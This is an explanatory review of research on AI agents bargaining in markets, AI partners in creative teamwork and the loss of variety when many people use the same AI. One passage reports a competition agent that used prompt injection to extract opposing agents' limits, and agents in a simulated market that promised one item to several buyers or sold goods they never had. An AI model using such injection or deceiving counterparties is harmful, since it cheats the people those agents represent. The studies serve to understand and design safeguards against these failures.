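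Anthropic's estimate compares people with Opus and people with Haiku inside the same markets, so it can't distinguish extra deals from deals displaced from other people. Comparing whole markets could. The real market, where every agent was Opus, produced 186 of the 782 deals across the four markets. The other three averaged about 199, although two of them included weaker agents. One all-Opus market is too few to draw a firm conclusion, but these totals give no sign that better agents increased the number of deals overall.

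Simulated negotiations make it easier to separate how often agents reach deals from how much they gain, because the researchers set the reservation prices. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, had five models from 2024 and 2025 buy from and sell to one another in 15,000 negotiations over a single item's price. When a deal could benefit both sides, deal rates ranged from 86% to 98%. The share of the surplus each model kept varied far more. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 11.6% when buying from OpenAI's o3, while o3 kept 61.8% when buying from DeepSeek's V3. In the bicycle example, those buyers would pay about $65 and $45, respectively.

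Combining the average deal rates with the average shares gives a rough estimate of how a buyer's results change after switching from the weakest buying agent to the strongest, assuming each negotiation has $40 at stake.

| Average per negotiation | Buyer uses Gemini 2.5 Flash | Buyer uses o3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's gain | $8.40 | $18.50 | +$10.10 |
| Seller's gain | $26.20 | $20.70 | −$5.50 |
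| Total | $34.60 | $39.20 | +$4.60 |

A little under half of the buyer's gain is new value from deals that would otherwise have failed, and the rest is money that sellers lose.

A strong agent can also reduce the two sides' combined gain. In a third of the negotiations, the buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum, so the right outcome was no deal. When o3 was the buyer, sellers still agreed to a losing price 5% of the time on average, and GPT-4.1 did so 11.5% of the time. In such a sale, the seller loses more than the buyer gains.

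A whole group may benefit when agents trade for people who can also act for themselves. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each person privately knew what each colour was worth to them. In each of three games, they could use an AI that suggested moves, one that commented on their plans, or a delegate that acted for them.

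Groups that could use the AI delegate achieved 8.4 percentage points more of the possible surplus than groups without AI (p = 0.033, or 0.10 after correcting for several comparisons). The other two kinds of help made no clear difference, partly because people ignored the suggestions or made them more cautious. The groups without AI came from an earlier experiment, so comparing against them gives weaker evidence than a randomised comparison would.

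In the delegate games, people who never used the AI for their own offers earned 21.6% more than people in the earlier groups. This suggests that the delegates were not simply exploiting people who bargained for themselves. But those people had chosen to do so, and may already have been better bargainers.

### What friendly agents achieve

Owners can choose how their own agent behaves, even though they can't choose the other side's model. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, tested this in a competition led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a bargaining agent. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and faced every other agent, in about 120,000 negotiations overall. One scenario was the sale of a chair, with only the price to settle. The other two, between a landlord and a tenant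 and between a recruiter and a candidate, covered several issues, which left room to create value by trading across them.

GPT-4.5 then scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy). For the two scenarios in which agents negotiated several issues, the table uses the researchers' estimates to compare an agent whose instructions scored 20 with one whose instructions scored 80.

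| | Effect of raising warmth from 20 to 80 |
|---|---|
| Chance of a deal | From about 60% to about 70% |
| Agent's own points, all negotiations | +156 |
| Both sides' points together, all negotiations | +328 |
| Agent's own points, only where there was a deal | −36 |
| Both sides' points together, only where there was a deal | No clear change |

Warm agents created value because their negotiations broke down less often. When they reached a deal, they got slightly worse terms (an agent typically earned about 1,800 points per deal). Dominant agents earned somewhat more from each deal but slightly reduced the total value. In the chair sale, warm agents again made more deals but did not earn significantly more money.

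The researchers did not assign warmth at random, so warm instructions may also have been better in other ways. For example, the full text of one entry with a warmth score of 0 was "Be the worst negotiator possible."

Warmth is also different from conceding. In the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, but it had the smallest share of the surplus and the lowest deal rate. The overall winner of the MIT competition worked out its priorities, its walkaway point and the other side's likely interests before it made an offer. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked near the top for creating value and for keeping it.

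It's less clear how well these results carry over to human counterparts. People's ratings of how the negotiation felt correlated moderately with those of AI agents (0.54), so a style that leaves a good impression on an AI tends to leave one on a person. But when Vaccaro and colleagues reported their results, 259 people had completed only 1,550 negotiations with the agents, about six per agent. The researchers estimated that a reliable ranking would need at least 100 per agent. The correlation also doesn't establish that warm agents make more deals with people, because it only covers impressions.

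### Misjudging the owner

Every calculation of surplus depends on the agent knowing what its owner wants. One participant in Project Deal arrived to collect a purchase and found that Claude had bought a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Claude had judged his taste well but misjudged his need for another snowboard. The purchase counted as a completed deal, but the snowboard may have been worth less to him than to the seller.

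A spending limit can mislead an agent in a similar way. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over real products such as phones, cars and houses. Buying agents won smaller discounts when they had bigger budgets, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between the highest and lowest. They tended to accept any price below the limit, although they were told to get the lowest price possible. Some revealed the budget when the seller asked, then paid more than the list price. The strongest models tested didn't overpay in this way, and newer ones may bargain harder. But an owner who gives an agent only a spending limit still hasn't told it how much the product is worth to them.

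### Deceiving the other side

Agents can also manipulate one another in ways that wouldn't work on people. The MIT entry that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection, which means hiding commands in an ordinary message so that another AI follows them. It got opposing agents to reveal what they were prepared to offer. Those agents then rated it among the worst 4% of counterparts, which kept it from winning the overall prize. A real market may have no such penalty, especially if buyer and seller never meet again.

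*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied dishonesty over a longer period in simulated second-hand markets of 100 agents each. After 30 simulated days, the researchers gave 20 agents in each market a new model or new instructions and watched for another week. Even with ordinary instructions to trade honestly, all five models tested sometimes promised one item to several buyers. The agents made 71 such attempts in total, and 107 when they had sales targets and deadlines.

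When the researchers told the agents to exploit other traders, average earnings rose from $20 to $33 a week. Most of the increase came from selling things the sellers had never had. This is worse than the transfer in the bicycle example, because the buyer pays and receives nothing of value. The share of agreed sales that went through with a missing or misdescribed item rose from 14% to 55% with GPT-5.4, but only from 13% to 16% with GPT-5.5.

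### Unequal agents

*Agentic Inequality* (2025) distinguishes three ways people's access to AI agents can differ: whether they have an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. A tenant might have a small free model on a phone while the landlord's company runs hundreds of copies of a better one.

In tests by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, having a weaker agent cost sellers more than buyers. The average sale price was about 9.5% lower when weak sellers faced a strong buyer than when both sides were strong, while weak buyers paid only about 2% more. Even small differences add up, though, for someone who buys everything through an agent. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) points out that agents could also reduce an existing inequality by weakening the power online platforms have over users. Someone whose agent can search everywhere depends less on what one shop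 chooses to display.

Having an AI agent can be a disadvantage when the other side is human. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) put 2,234 people in groups of three to divide 12 points. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. Every player was human, but the screen labelled some as AI. In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less.

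The gap was about as large when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person, so people may be worse off when an AI represents them. About 70% of the gap came from worse terms within agreements rather than from being excluded from them, so checking only whether everyone is included in the deal would miss most of the problem.

### Rules for a market of agents

At a minimum, such a market should leave nobody worse off than if they had made no deal. Software can enforce part of this by blocking any price outside a limit that the owner has confirmed. That would have prevented GPT-4.1's sales at a loss, but not the purchase of the second snowboard. To prevent that, the agent needed to check with the buyer before closing the deal.

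*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* discusses two proposals for dividing the surplus more fairly: a basic agent for everyone, and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. But equally capable agents can still split it unequally. When o3 bargained with itself, the seller kept 67.7% of the surplus, partly because sellers named the first price.

Another approach is to make bargaining skill matter less. Each agent could privately report its owner's limit, and the market could set the price halfway between the two. If the seller's agent honestly reports $30 and the buyer's agent honestly reports $70, the bicycle sells for $50 and each side gains $20. But the buyer's agent can do better by reporting $50, which lowers the price to $40. If the seller's agent also exaggerates and reports $60, there is no sale and the combined gain of $40 is lost.

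A price fixed in advance removes this temptation. If the market sets a price of $50 and each agent can only accept or refuse, neither gains by lying and a clever agent has no advantage over a simple one. But some worthwhile trades fail, because a buyer who would pay $45 can't buy the bicycle even though the seller would take $40.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this kind of trade-off is unavoidable when neither side knows the other's limit or whether a worthwhile deal exists. In that case, no rule can at once ensure that every worthwhile trade happens, make honesty each side's best strategy, leave neither side worse off and run without outside money.

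Competition between buyers helps. In a sealed auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, neither Ana nor Ben can gain by bidding anything but their true limit. Ana would bid $70 and Ben $50, so Ana, who values the bicycle more, would get it for $50. The seller could still be tempted to set too high a minimum price. Agents may also fail to follow their own interests. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found that whether LLM agents bid truthfully in this type of auction depended on the model.

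An auction also removes the reward for responding first, and collecting offers for an hour before anyone can accept one would have a similar effect. In the simulated market in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), customers' agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so responding quickly gave 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality.

Simple checks may be the most effective protection against dishonesty. A market could reserve an item as soon as its seller accepts an offer, so that no agent can promise it twice. It could also hold the buyer's money until the buyer has inspected the goods. When Wang and colleagues recalculated their results as if inspections always caught missing or misdescribed items and buyers refused them, exploitative instructions raised earnings only from $17.65 to $18.18 a week.

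In the scripted tests in *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026), such safeguards increased the total value only when sellers had a specific way of destroying it. Otherwise they could merely redistribute value or reduce it. If nearly every seller is honest, a rule that makes each buyer wait a day for an inspection could do more harm than the fraud it prevents.

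## Creative work in teams that include AI

Creative work involves generating ideas, selecting among them, and developing the chosen one. A team designing a product does this without a correct answer to find or an opponent to bargain with. If a company wants people to replace their toothbrushes more often, for example, its team might think of bristles that fade, a subscription, and a reminder on the pack. The team then has to choose one and work out the design, the cost and the advertising.

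An AI can take part at every stage of creative work. It can suggest ideas, ask questions that prompt people to think of their own, compare the options, and write the plan or draw the packaging. It may help at one stage and do harm at another, so the quality of the finished work doesn't show where it made a difference.

In early trials, teams were willing to adopt an AI's ideas. *AI-Augmented Brainwriting* (2024) describes five student teams that used GPT-3 in brainwriting, in which people write ideas down and build on each other's instead of taking turns to speak. All five chose a project based at least partly on an idea from GPT-3. This doesn't show that the ideas were better than those the students would have had without it.

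### Prompts during a live brainstorm

An AI can also help people generate ideas without contributing any itself. *Exploring the Potential of AI to Augment Thinking Within and In-between Meetings* (Rayan and Dow, 2026) summarises two studies of short written cues that appear while people brainstorm aloud.

In the first, published in 2024, human facilitators played the part of the AI. They listened to online brainstorms and sent cues asking participants to go deeper, consider a new angle, try a different technique or watch the time. Cues to consider a new angle were the most likely to change the direction of the conversation. Participants missed nearly half the cues and often ignored those that came too early or too late.

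For the second study, published in 2025, the researchers built CueTip, which transcribes a conversation and uses AI to write a cue every minute. They added a chime and a visual alert so that people would notice the cues. The researchers randomly assigned pairs to brainstorm with or without cues, either face to face or from separate rooms.

With the cues, the ideas and the conversation covered a wider range of topics, but the number of ideas did not increase significantly. This makes sense, because a cue gives a pair something new to talk about but also takes time to read.

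Pairs who paid attention to more cues also produced ideas on a wider range of topics, but this is only an association, and curiosity might explain both. People sitting together noticed more of the cues than people in separate rooms.

Some participants said the cues restarted a flagging discussion, while others found that they interrupted a good one. The cues also tended to be repetitive. CueTip wrote cues every minute whether or not the pair needed help, so a better timing rule might reduce the interruptions. The researchers did not measure whether the wider range of topics led to a better idea.

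### One person with AI, or two people without it

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026) reports a much larger experiment, run in 2024 at Procter & Gamble, which makes household goods such as razors and nappies. The experiment covered the work from a first list of ideas to a finished proposal. The 791 participants worked in either research and development (R&D) or commercial roles, and each spent a day on a real problem from their own part of the business.

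The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from R&D and one from the commercial side, who worked together by video call. People given the chatbot also received an hour's training in how to use it, so the results show the effect of the chatbot and the training together.

Experts rated each proposal's quality from 1 to 10 without knowing how it had been produced. The table shows, in standard deviations, how quality and emotions differed from those of people who worked alone without AI.

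| | One person | Two people | One person with AI | Two people with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 154 | 115 | 155 | 126 |
| Quality | – | +0.24 | +0.37 | +0.39 |
| Proposals in the top 10% | 5.8% | 9.5% | 7.7% | 15.0% |
| Positive emotions | – | +0.27 | +0.46 | +0.64 |
| Negative emotions | – | +0.14 | −0.23 | −0.24 |

The best-known finding, that one person with AI matched two people without it, comes from comparing the 0.37 for the person with AI to the 0.24 for the pair. The difference favours the person with AI, but the reported standard errors imply that this person's proposals could have been anywhere from about 0.09 standard deviations worse than a pair's to 0.35 better.

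Pairs with AI scored 0.15 higher than pairs without it, but chance could easily explain this difference (p = 0.24). The benefit of AI is therefore much clearer for people working alone than for those who already work in pairs.

If everyone already has AI, the company has to decide whether a second person is worth the cost. There is little sign that adding one improves average quality. Pairs with AI scored only 0.02 higher than individuals with AI, and given the standard errors, the true difference could plausibly be about 0.2 in either direction.

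The case for pairs is stronger if the company mainly wants exceptional proposals. Based on the percentages, 19 of the 126 pairs with AI produced a proposal in the top 10%, compared with 12 of the 155 individuals with AI. This difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.061), and the researchers had not planned in advance to focus on top proposals.

Pairs also use twice as many people per proposal. At these rates, 100 employees would produce about eight top proposals whether they worked alone with AI or in pairs. In pairs, they would submit 50 proposals instead of 100, so managers would have fewer weak ones to read. This matters if reading proposals takes a lot of time or if managers often overlook the best ones.

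AI also made the proposals much longer. People working alone wrote an average of 381 words without AI and about 886 with it, and many kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences. The benefit of AI probably did not come only from evaluators being impressed by the extra detail. Among proposals written without AI, longer ones did not score higher, and AI had already improved the short ideas that people listed at the start.

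The experiment had no proposals written by AI alone, so it can't measure synergy, the amount by which people and AI together outperform the better of the two working alone. The participants were also mostly strangers who worked together for a day, so an established team might gain more from a second person, or less.

### Better ideas but weaker choices

Everyone in the Procter & Gamble experiment had to list five ideas, choose one and develop it, so the researchers could look at each stage separately.

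AI raised the average quality of the five ideas on each list. The gap between the best and worst idea stayed about the same, so AI seems to have improved good and bad ideas alike. But people who used AI were worse at picking their best idea. Pairs without AI picked it about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for individuals and pairs with AI. Picking at random would succeed 20% of the time.

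An invented example shows how much this could matter. Say a pair without AI has ideas worth 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 points, and AI makes each idea one point better. When people miss their best idea, assume they are equally likely to choose any of the others.

| | Best idea | Chance of choosing it | Average of the other four | Expected quality of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 8 | 50% | 5.5 | 6.75 |
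| With AI | 9 | 37% | 6.5 | 7.43 |
| With AI, if people chose as well as pairs without it | 9 | 50% | 6.5 | 7.75 |

AI still helps in this example, but choosing less well loses about a third of the one-point gain. In the experiment too, the ideas that people with AI picked were better, even though they were worse at choosing among their ideas.

The researchers suggest that the AI's flattering replies may have made people less critical. But people with AI were 9.2 percentage points less likely than people working alone without it to expect their proposal to rank in the top 10%, which fits poorly with that explanation. Another possible explanation is that people find it harder to judge ideas they didn't fully work out themselves.

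A team might try to avoid the problem by using AI only to generate ideas, then choosing among them without it. But some participants may already have chosen without consulting the AI. If they judged the ideas badly because they hadn't thought them through, they would need more time to consider them, or colleagues who could look at them afresh.

### Filling in for a colleague's expertise

Procter & Gamble pairs R&D staff with commercial staff because each group tends to overlook problems the other would notice. An engineer might propose a better hinge that nobody wants to buy, while a marketer might propose a pack that the factory can't make.

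Among people working alone without AI, R&D staff proposed more technical solutions than commercial staff. With AI, this difference largely disappeared. Experts did not rate technical proposals significantly higher or lower than commercial ones, so a more even mix of the two may not have improved quality by itself.

The researchers also report that pairs without AI tended to produce either technical or commercial proposals, probably because one partner dominated, and that AI led to more of a mix. The evidence for this is weaker. Pairs scored 0.564 without AI and 0.482 with it on the statistic used to detect two separate clusters. But a perfectly even spread scores about 0.556, so the proposals from pairs without AI barely split into two groups.

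AI seems to have been especially useful to people who rarely develop new products. Working alone with AI, they scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than similar people working alone without it. When two such people worked together without AI, they scored only 0.02 standard deviations higher than those working alone, though that estimate is imprecise.

People with AI also reported a greater rise in enthusiasm, energy and excitement during the task. For individuals, AI had a larger effect on these feelings than a human partner did. Anxiety, frustration and distress fell relative to the levels reported by people working alone without AI, but for pairs the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for factors such as experience and earlier use of AI.

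These feelings may not last. The participants had joined a company programme to learn about AI, so those who got to use it may have been excited partly because they were doing what they came for. A calmer team isn't necessarily more creative, since disagreement can lead people to improve an idea.

### An AI partner that edits the work

The chatbot at Procter & Gamble answered questions, and people copied what they wanted into their proposals. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) studied an AI that could work directly on what the team was making. They had 2,234 people make advertisements for a think tank's annual report, each paired with another person or an AI.

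The partners shared a screen with a chat window, a text editor and an image tool. Every ten seconds, the software prompted the AI, based on GPT-4o, to decide whether to act. The AI could write messages, edit the text, and choose or generate images, but it couldn't submit an ad. Each team had 40 minutes to make as many good ads as it could. The teams submitted 11,024 ads, which another 1,168 people rated.

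The researchers chose each person's partner at random, so the differences in the next table are effects of having an AI partner instead of a human one.

| | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| Ads per person | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Ads per team | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Text quality, 1 to 7 | – | +0.32 |
| Image quality, 1 to 7 | – | −0.14 |
| Rated likelihood of clicking, 1 to 7 | – | No clear difference |
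| Messages sent per person | – | +56% |
| Share of messages about the task | – | +9 points |
| Share of social or emotional messages | – | −11 points |
| Edits to the text per person | – | −73% |
| Share of the text written by the partner | 50% | 58% |

Counting only human labour, people with an AI partner produced 50% more ads each than people working with another person. Two people working together still made more ads (7.6) than one person with AI, but they would make about 11.6 between them if each had an AI partner instead.

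The result doesn't show how much the AI itself contributed, because nobody worked alone. Two people have to discuss and agree on every ad, and in this experiment both had to confirm each ad before submitting it. A person working alone would also have avoided these delays, and might have produced more than 3.9 ads without AI.

People with an AI partner spent less time typing and more time giving instructions, such as asking for a different headline or image. They also exchanged fewer jokes and apologies. Someone who might hesitate to ask a colleague for a fifth version of a headline has less reason to worry about overworking an AI.

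Teams that included AI may have received higher text ratings partly because they left less of the text blank. Teams of two people were about 15 to 17 percentage points less likely to fill in each of an ad's three pieces of text. Raters judged whether the text was "present, clear, relevant, and engaging", so a missing description would lower the score even if the rest was well written.

The lower image ratings are weaker evidence about current AI because the experiment took place in October 2024, with GPT-4o choosing pictures and an older model, DALL-E 3, generating them. Ju and Aral expect AI's skill with images to improve. They also suggest that two people may choose better pictures because they talk over their disagreements.

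### Five million views and no overall winner

Ju and Aral then showed about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times and got 7,546 clicks. Ads made with AI did about as well as ads made by two people, with no significant difference in how often people clicked, how much each click cost, or how long readers spent on the report.

The researchers argue that this hides a benefit. AI improved the ads' text, and ads with better text got more clicks. They estimate that AI raised the click rate by about 1% through better text alone. This effect is very small. About 150 of every 100,000 views led to a click, so a 1% increase would add one or two clicks.

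The estimate also assumes that better text caused the extra clicks. The researchers randomly assigned partners but not text quality, so careful teams may have written better text and also done something else that attracted readers. The comparison of all the ads is safer evidence, and it showed no clear advantage for either kind of team.

AI partners also made the ads more alike. The researchers used software to convert each ad's text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how far each ad was from the average for its kind of team. The distance was 0.094 smaller for people with an AI partner (p < 0.001), on a scale where identical meanings score 0.

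All the AI partners ran on the same model with the same basic instructions, which would tend to make their text similar. Unfinished ads may also have exaggerated the difference, because an ad with only a headline is probably further from the average than a complete one. Proposals written with AI at Procter & Gamble were also more alike, so the finding isn't limited to advertising. The variety that remains across all teams matters to a company that runs many of them.

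### What heavy delegators have in common

People also worked with their AI partners in different ways. Some let the AI write almost everything, while others rewrote its text or chatted with it as they would with a colleague. Ju and Aral compared these habits with the results, but they didn't assign the habits at random, so the comparisons can't show how changing a habit would affect the results.

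People who let the AI write more of their text had higher-rated text, but they submitted fewer ads, and their ads were more alike. Each additional ten percentage points of AI-written text was associated with a text rating 0.03 points higher and about 0.14 fewer ads per person. The AI may have written better than these people would have. But people who delegated heavily may also have been less interested in the task, which would explain why they submitted fewer ads.

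The AI's share of the writing rose by 6.6 percentage points in the minutes after someone praised its work, but praise had no such effect between two people. People may have tested the AI, liked the result and then given it more to do.

Ju and Aral also conclude that people with an AI partner did better when they kept to the task, but the figures support this only weakly. In teams of two people, those who talked more about the task made fewer ads, and those who socialised more made more ads. With an AI partner, both associations almost disappeared, and someone whose messages were all about the task would be expected to make only about half an ad more than someone who never mentioned it.

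Among people with an AI partner, those who focused more on the task had higher-rated ads, but the difference was again small. When the share of a person's messages about the task was ten percentage points higher, the text of their ads was rated about 0.03 points higher.

Talking more about the task had no significant link with the variety of people's ads. The researchers add that task-focused people avoided the loss of variety, but this result does not show that their ads were as varied as those made by two people.

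Of the people with an AI partner, 94.5% realised it was an AI, although the researchers revealed this only at the end. Those who realised sent more messages and focused more on the task. Again, people used to AI may have been quicker both to recognise it and to give it direct instructions.

### People explore and AI refines

Making an ad or a new product involves searching through possible ideas, and a group can spend too long on a poor one. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of search with a game that has a hidden target, so they could measure how close each group came to it.

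The target was a word such as "compass" or "satellite". Each game had ten rounds, and in each round one player made ten guesses. Software scored each guess by how similar its meaning was to the target's, and gave about 202 points for the target itself. The next player saw only the best guess so far and its score.

In some games a different person played each of the ten rounds, in others one person played all ten, and in others Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played all ten. In the mixed games, the researchers randomly assigned each round to a person or to Gemini, and didn't tell people that some guesses might come from an AI.

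The mixed groups had the highest average score, and Gemini alone had the lowest. Groups of people scored in between, and did better when the player changed each round. The mixed groups showed synergy by the definition given earlier, because they outscored both people and AI working without the other.

Li and colleagues attribute the result to a difference in how people and AI searched. When the best guess had a low score, people often tried something unrelated, and when it had a high score, they stayed closer to it. Gemini playing alone stayed close to the previous guess in 99% of rounds, however poor that guess was.

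A typical game might go as follows, with invented guesses. The target is "compass" and the best guess so far is "violin". Gemini tries "cello", "viola" and "flute", none of which is much closer. The next player, a person, gives up on music and tries "map". On its next turn, Gemini tries "atlas" and "chart" and soon reaches "compass". Gemini stays close to the best guess in both rounds, but this works only once somebody has found the right area.

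The scores fit this account. Gemini scored much higher in mixed groups than with copies of itself, while people scored about the same in mixed groups as with other people. Li and colleagues describe this as people and AI adapting to each other. People did guess a wider variety of words in mixed groups, but Gemini could have scored higher without adapting, because staying close to a guess works better when the guess is good.

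The mixed groups' advantage was also mainly speed. The overall score averages all ten rounds, so groups that get close early score higher. The all-human groups improved sharply around the seventh and eighth rounds and had caught up with the mixed groups by the end. A team with a week to find an idea may therefore gain less from mixing people and AI than a team with an hour.

### Would two different AIs do as well?

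The mixed groups may have benefited simply from having two kinds of player. To test this, Li and colleagues ran games in which Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 shared the rounds.

| Players | Average best score | Share of guesses in a game that were different words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 only | 64.1 | 29% |
| Gemini only | 65.3 | 37% |
| Gemini and GPT-5.1 | 72.8 | 37% |
| People and Gemini | 87.8 | 58% |

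The two models did better together than either did alone, so some of the benefit comes from mixing different players. But adding GPT-5.1 to Gemini raised the score by about 7.6 points, while adding people raised it by 22.5.

Making Gemini's choices more random did not raise its score either, though it guessed slightly more varied words. In the colour game described earlier, by contrast, bots that made a few random choices freed groups that had got stuck. A random change is quite likely to help when there are only three colours, but very unlikely to when there are hundreds of thousands of words. People also timed their unusual guesses better, making more of them when the current guess was poor.

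Newer models have overtaken both of these and may be better at abandoning a bad idea. The statistical tests also overstate how certain the differences are, because they treated the rounds of a game as independent when each depends on the one before. The gap between people and GPT-5.1 as partners is still large.

The game also made selection easy. The software scored every guess at once and passed on the best one, so no group could overlook its best idea. At Procter & Gamble, people had to judge for themselves, and those with AI missed their best idea nearly two-thirds of the time. Real teams have no automatic score to show them when a person's unusual suggestion is better than everything they have tried.

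## Loss of variety when many people create with the same AI

At Procter & Gamble and in the advertising experiment, work that people made with AI was more alike than work made without it. Nobody could have noticed this from writing a single proposal, because seeing the similarity requires comparing many people's work.

### Measuring collective diversity

Collective diversity is the average distance between the outputs in a set, such as all the stories entered in a competition. Software called an embedding model first turns each text into a list of numbers, as in the advertising experiment. The lists are then compared in pairs using cosine similarity, which was also used to compare priorities in the jersey dispute. It is close to 1 for texts about the same thing and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

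collective diversity = average of (1 − similarity) over all pairs

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this measure of diversity with three products for students: an adjustable book holder, a laptop riser, and a strap that attaches a water bottle to a backpack. If the similarity is 0.8 between the holder and the riser, 0.1 between the holder and the strap, and 0.3 between the riser and the strap, the distances (1 minus similarity) are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.7. Diversity is the average distance, 0.6. Replacing the strap with a phone stand at a distance of 0.2 from both other products would reduce diversity to 0.2.

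The embedding measure mostly captures differences in ideas rather than wording. When Terwiesch and colleagues had an AI rewrite human and AI product ideas, 80% to 90% of the gap in diversity between them remained. For *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026), three people sorted batches of 20 answers into groups that expressed the same hypothesis. They found an average of 7.5 groups among unaided answers and 1.8 among answers from a single AI model. Across ten batches, the number of groups correlated closely with the embedding measure (0.98).

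A high variety score doesn't mean the ideas are good, since gibberish is very different from everything else. Rewording a story can raise the score slightly without changing the plot. The average can also be high when ideas form two tight clusters that are far apart, with everything between them unexplored. Scores also depend on the embedding model, so a 0.4 in one study isn't comparable to a 0.4 in another that used a different model.

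### When a group needs variety

Suppose four people each have an idea, first without AI and then with it.

| | Scores | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5, 5, 6, 8 | 6 | 8 |
| With the same AI | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7 |

If the four are shop assistants answering different customers, the company uses every answer, so it needs a high average, and AI helps. If they are designers and the company will make only one product, only the best idea matters, so the company is better off without AI.

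But the designers benefit only if the company can recognise the best idea. If it picks the 8 with probability p and otherwise picks one of the other three at random, the expected score is 8p + 5.33(1 − p), which exceeds 7 only if p is above 62.5%. Pairs without AI at Procter & Gamble picked their best idea about half the time, which would give an expected score of 6.67 here. A wide range of ideas is therefore most valuable to a group that can test them before choosing.

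Ideas can also be similar in content without being equally good. Terwiesch and colleagues compared 200 product ideas from students with 200 from GPT-4. GPT-4's ideas were much more alike, with an average similarity above 0.41, compared with 0.22 for the students' ideas. But college-age people said they were more likely to buy GPT-4's products, and 35 of the 40 top-rated ideas came from GPT-4. Its ideas were better on average and varied in quality about as much as the students' ideas. The loss in the example happens only when AI narrows the range of quality as well as content.

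Variety in content is still useful when early ratings may be wrong. If a company backs ten desk organisers and students turn out not to want one, all ten will fail.

### Better stories that are more alike

The finding that AI can help individuals while reducing variety goes back to *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024). Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories, at first without knowing which writers had been offered AI.

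| Compared with writing alone | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness (such as suitability for readers and publishers) | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the other stories, 0 to 100 | +0.87 | +0.72 |

The rise in similarity was small in points, but it equaled about a tenth of the 8.1-point range in the scores of unaided stories. The writers who were least creative on an earlier word test gained the most in quality, while the most creative gained little.

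Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma. Each writer has a reason to use AI, but if they all use it, readers get a narrower choice of stories. The writers couldn't paste in the AI's text or discuss the idea with it, and they got no bonus for originality, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people use AI freely.

### How the loss grows with adoption

Nguyen and colleagues studied what happens as a growing share of people use the same AI. More than 2,000 people either proposed a hypothesis, for example about why stars were disappearing one by one, or wrote a very short story containing three given words.

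If a share x of people use AI, two answers picked at random are both unaided with probability (1 − x)², both aided with probability x², and one of each with probability 2x(1 − x). This gives:

diversity = (1 − x)²·U + x²·A + 2x(1 − x)·M

U is the average distance between two unaided answers, A between two aided answers, and M between an aided and an unaided answer. In one of the researchers' tests, answers taken directly from GPT-5.4 were 0.33 times as diverse as unaided answers. The following results use U = 1 and A = 0.33, and assume that M = 1.

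| Share of people who copy the AI's answer | Collective diversity |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.83 |
| 75% | 0.62 |
| 100% | 0.33 |

Diversity falls by only four points when the first quarter of users adopt the AI, but by 29 points when the last quarter do. A company that tries out an AI with a few teams could therefore miss most of the eventual loss.

In the main experiment, the researchers simulated adoption by mixing aided and unaided answers. They checked this method by letting 50 people choose whether to use the AI's answers. Half did, and diversity was 0.84, close to the 0.83 predicted by mixing. The method was less accurate for quality, which was lower than predicted.

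Under the formula, some AI use can also increase variety. A mixture of aided and unaided answers can be more diverse than either group alone if aided answers are further from unaided ones than unaided answers are from each other. Nguyen and colleagues found several cases of this when the AI drew on multiple models and personas.

### Can simulated people replace diverse ones?

If AI can imitate people from many backgrounds, a company might not need to recruit them. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) tested whether AI can do this. In the study, 644 people each wrote and explained metaphors for four experiences, such as sitting through a boring class. About half were native English speakers, and the rest had 34 other native languages between them.

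Some participants had no AI, some saw five AI-written metaphors before writing their own, and some wrote a metaphor and then saw AI suggestions for explaining it. The table shows how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others, so a lower figure means more variety.

| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggested metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
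| AI suggested only explanations | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Without AI, non-native speakers produced more varied metaphors than native speakers (p = 0.003). When AI suggested metaphors, the difference was too small to detect, but this narrowing could be due to chance (p = 0.28). The experiment therefore doesn't establish that AI removes the benefit of a diverse group.

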